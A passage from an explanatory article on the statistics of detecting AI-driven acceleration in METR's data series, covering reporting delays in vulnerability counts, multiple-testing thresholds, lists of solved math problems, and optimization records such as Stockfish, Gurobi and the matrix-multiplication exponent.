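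One remedy for reporting delays is to divide each count by the share usually reported by that age. If that share is 40%, a count of 40 becomes 100. The corrected figure has a standard error of 16, compared with 10 for a complete count of 100, and it is wrong if the delay has changed. Another remedy is to compare each year's data as they stood on the same calendar date, such as the 2026 count as of 1 August 2026 with the 2025 count as of 1 August 2025.

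Dating discoveries by disclosure avoids the false collapse but can create a false speed-up. If the rate of discovery stays at 100 a month while the delay before disclosure shrinks from three months to one over half a year, there will be 800 disclosures in that half-year instead of 600. The count then returns to 100 a month, which looks like a slowdown. Microsoft's vulnerabilities carry the date of the fix, so faster fixing could explain part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of a rate 2.5 times as high over seven months.

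Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used have a longer delay, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 10% more of these vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45%. The gap may close later, or the additional flaws may be less useful to attackers.

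#### Naming the date

METR chose January 2026 "for concreteness", as a time when AI's effects might become visible. Using one date for every series prevents the analyst from picking the most flattering date for each. If the choice doesn't depend on the data, the threshold for a change in one coefficient drops from 2.95 standard errors to 1.96. METR published the date when more than seven months of 2026 data already existed, so the lower threshold isn't fully justified for its first analysis. It is justified for data that arrive after August, because METR can no longer adjust the date to fit them.

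Testing for a break at a single date still leaves the problem of testing many series. METR examined 22, so at the 5% level about one should show a significant break by chance. Dividing the 5% equally among the 22 series raises the threshold to about 3.05 standard errors. All four rises in the table exceed that if *φ* is 1.

The fixed date can also be wrong. New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, averaged 368 a month in 2025 on the preprint server arXiv. There were 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July, so the rise came after January. A test that compared all of 2026 with 2025 would still detect the rise but understate how high the rate had become. The rate of solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős first rose in 2024, before the fixed date. METR has no good explanation for that increase. It dates each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, which the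 website's owner advises against.

#### Lists of famous problems

Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. METR notes three more results since then, one of which settles half a problem. At the old rate, 28% of years would have three or more results, so METR is right to describe this as only a possible acceleration. Five in a year would be significant in a one-sided test, but the test would have 80% power only if the true rate rose at least 3.6-fold.

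A slowdown would be harder to detect. At the old rate, there is a 16% chance of a year without a solution, and a complete stop would become statistically significant only after about 19 months. Detecting a halved rate would take decades. Green's list also gets shorter as people solve its problems, and the easier ones probably go first, so the number solved per year may fall even if mathematicians and AI systems improve at a constant rate.

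Combining lists of problems can increase the number of events, but some may be duplicates that add no evidence. For example, Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026 to solve Problem 44 on Green's list, which is also Problem 1202 on the Erdős list, so adding the two lists would count his solution twice.

#### Optimization records

METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, but the series it combined differ greatly in statistical power. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013. Testers play each development build 20,000 times against the same fixed opponent, which keeps the measurement error for recent builds to about 3 points, or three weeks of progress. If that were the only source of noise, even one test a month would be enough to detect a halving of the pace within four months. The lack of a break in this series is therefore fairly strong evidence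 that the pace hasn't changed much.

The series for Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, has no power to detect a change in January 2026 because it includes no releases after that date. Its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 brought speedups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. The next release would have to be about 30% faster to fall outside the 95% prediction interval.

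The record for multiplying large matrices has a similar weakness, because improvements are rare. The exponent measures how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, and six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. METR saw no acceleration, but at a rate of one improvement every 28 months, there is a 78% chance of seeing none in seven months, and still a 61% chance if the rate has doubled. If mathematicians proved that no method could beat a certain exponent, the record would stop improving once it reached that limit, and an analyst still tracking it could mistake that for a slowdown.

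Public records may also miss a growing share of discoveries. METR thinks it plausible that AI companies are finding better algorithms at an increasing rate and keeping them secret. If the number of discoveries doubled while the published share fell from 80% to 40%, the public count would stay flat. This is the same problem as a growing error in estimates of training compute, and more public data would not reveal it.
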